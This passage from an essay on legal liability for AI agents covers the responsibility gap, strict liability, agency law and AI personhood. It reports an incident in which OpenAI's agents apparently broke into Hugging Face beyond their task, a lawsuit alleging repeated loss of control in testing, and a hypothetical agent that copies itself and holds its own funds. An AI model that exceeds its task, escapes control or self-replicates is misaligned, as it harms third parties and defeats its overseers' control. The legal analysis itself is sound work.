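- how hard its behavior is to explain
- where it was in use, and how risky that setting was

The first two resemble philosophers' tests for agency, but the others have little to do with whether a system acts. Winning the trust of lonely people doesn't make a chatbot more of an agent, though its maker may deserve closer scrutiny. Gervais and Nay ask when a court should hold a person or company accountable for what an AI system did, and they think the court can decide that without deciding what the system is.

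### The responsibility gap

In Ortiz's case, the storage company was careless. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He reasoned that we hold people responsible for what a machine does because they know how it will behave and can control it. When a crane drops its load, we blame the manufacturer if the operator followed the manual, and the operator if he ignored it. But a machine that keeps learning changes the rules it follows, so in time neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

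Released language models do not fit his description exactly, because their weights are fixed. The problem still arises, though, since their makers may not know what habits training has produced.

A common reply is that makers should answer for the risks they choose to run. The owner of a guard dog is responsible when it bites someone, even if she couldn't have foreseen that particular bite, because she knew that dogs bite and chose to keep one.

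On November 16, 2026, California made this argument when it sued OpenAI over the July break-in. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment for testing models it knew were dangerous. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court had ruled on these claims when that article appeared.

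In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Singling out OpenAI may be unfair, but the spokesperson's point is a poor answer to the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because labs that know about a problem can expect it to occur.

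The reply to Matthias works less well the first time something goes wrong. The law professor Ryan Calo says in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard" to prove now that such attacks have begun. The gap therefore shrinks with each incident, but this does not help the first victim. If a careful company's system does a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, the victim cannot win a negligence claim, and AB 316 does not change that.

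If strict liability applied to AI agents, Ortiz would not have to show that anyone was careless. The Assembly committee explains that the law already applies it to the owners of dangerous animals and to some other dangerous activities. But even a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would have to pay, which might discourage useful products as well as reckless ones.

Even strict liability would settle only who pays. A dog owner who locked the gate and checked the fence may owe a bitten neighbor money without deserving any blame. Matthias may therefore be right that nobody is to blame for some of the harm that learning machines do. Nobody is to blame either when a car's brakes fail because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, and we do not usually conclude that the brakes are to blame instead.

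### Why programs are not agents in law

Air Canada spoke of its chatbot alongside its agents, but the law has not treated programs as agents, because an agent in common law must be a person who agrees to act under another's control. An employee who buys paper for an office has agreed to do so, and her employer could sue her if she took a bribe from a supplier. Software that replaces her has not agreed to anything in the legal sense and has no money to pay damages.

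Courts also had the simpler option of treating the program as a tool of whoever uses it. In 1972, a U.S. appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had renewed, reasoning that a computer operates only as its human programmers direct. This is Lovelace's view of machines, and it does not describe a trained model well, but the result does not depend on it. State Farm chose to let a computer handle its policies, and its customers needed to rely on what the computer sent them. Both points apply equally to a chatbot whose answers nobody wrote.

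A company can face less liability if the law treats its program as a tool rather than an agent. An employer is usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a program does the same thing, the plaintiff may have to prove that the company itself was careless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent "very differently". Describing AI systems as agents could therefore make companies liable more often in this area of law, though critics of the word "rogue" worry that such descriptions help companies avoid responsibility.

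The Assembly committee raises the possibility that companies might then argue that the AI agent had gone beyond its duties. OpenAI's agents did exceed their task in July. But employers often lose this argument. For example, a bakery that forbids its driver to speed may still have to pay if he speeds on his way to deliver a cake and hits a parked car.

### Legal personhood

A more drastic option, which Harari asked about at Davos, is to make AI systems legal persons, able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, and the Whanganui River in New Zealand has been one since 2017. Granting or refusing personhood would not show whether an AI system is an agent. No one took the river's status to mean that it acts for reasons, and ten-year-olds act for reasons even though most contracts don't bind them.

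Also in 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most advanced robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. The proposal did not become law.

The best practical argument for personhood concerns systems that have no owner. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) observes that California knew whom to sue because the July agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, imagines an AI agent called Lucy that copies itself to a rented server and controls its own money. Nobody has documented such a system. If one caused harm and nobody could trace its makers, AB 316 would be useless, because there would be no defendant to use the defence it forbids. A victim might recover something if the law let her sue Lucy and collect from its funds.

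This works only if a court can seize the money, and if it can, personhood may not be necessary. Courts can already seize a ship to pay for damage it caused, without supposing that the ship did anything wrong. A legislature could let courts do the same with an AI agent's account.

A different argument for personhood is that AI systems might be able to suffer and would then need enforceable rights. Evidence that they have aims would not be enough to support this argument.

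The main objection to AI personhood is that it would let companies shift blame to the AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against ideas that might let companies that have profited from AI "ultimately avoid liability" for the harm it does. The storage company could register its AI agent as a person with $500 in assets and tell Ortiz to sue the agent. Lawmakers could require the agent to carry insurance, but they could just as well require the storage company to carry it.

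It is also unclear how the law would deter an AI system. A fine influences a company because the people who run it want to keep their money. The Assembly committee quotes another scholar, Simon Chesterman, who notes that a company's rights and duties can always be traced back to human agency. A fine would influence an AI agent only if the agent had lasting aims that losing money would frustrate, and could change its behaviour to avoid the loss. Punishing a system without such aims would not change how it behaves, so the law here would depend on the questions philosophers ask about agency.

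A court would also have to know which system it was punishing. If Lucy had copied itself to a second server before the court ordered it to pay damages, the judge would need to decide whether one copy or both owed the money.
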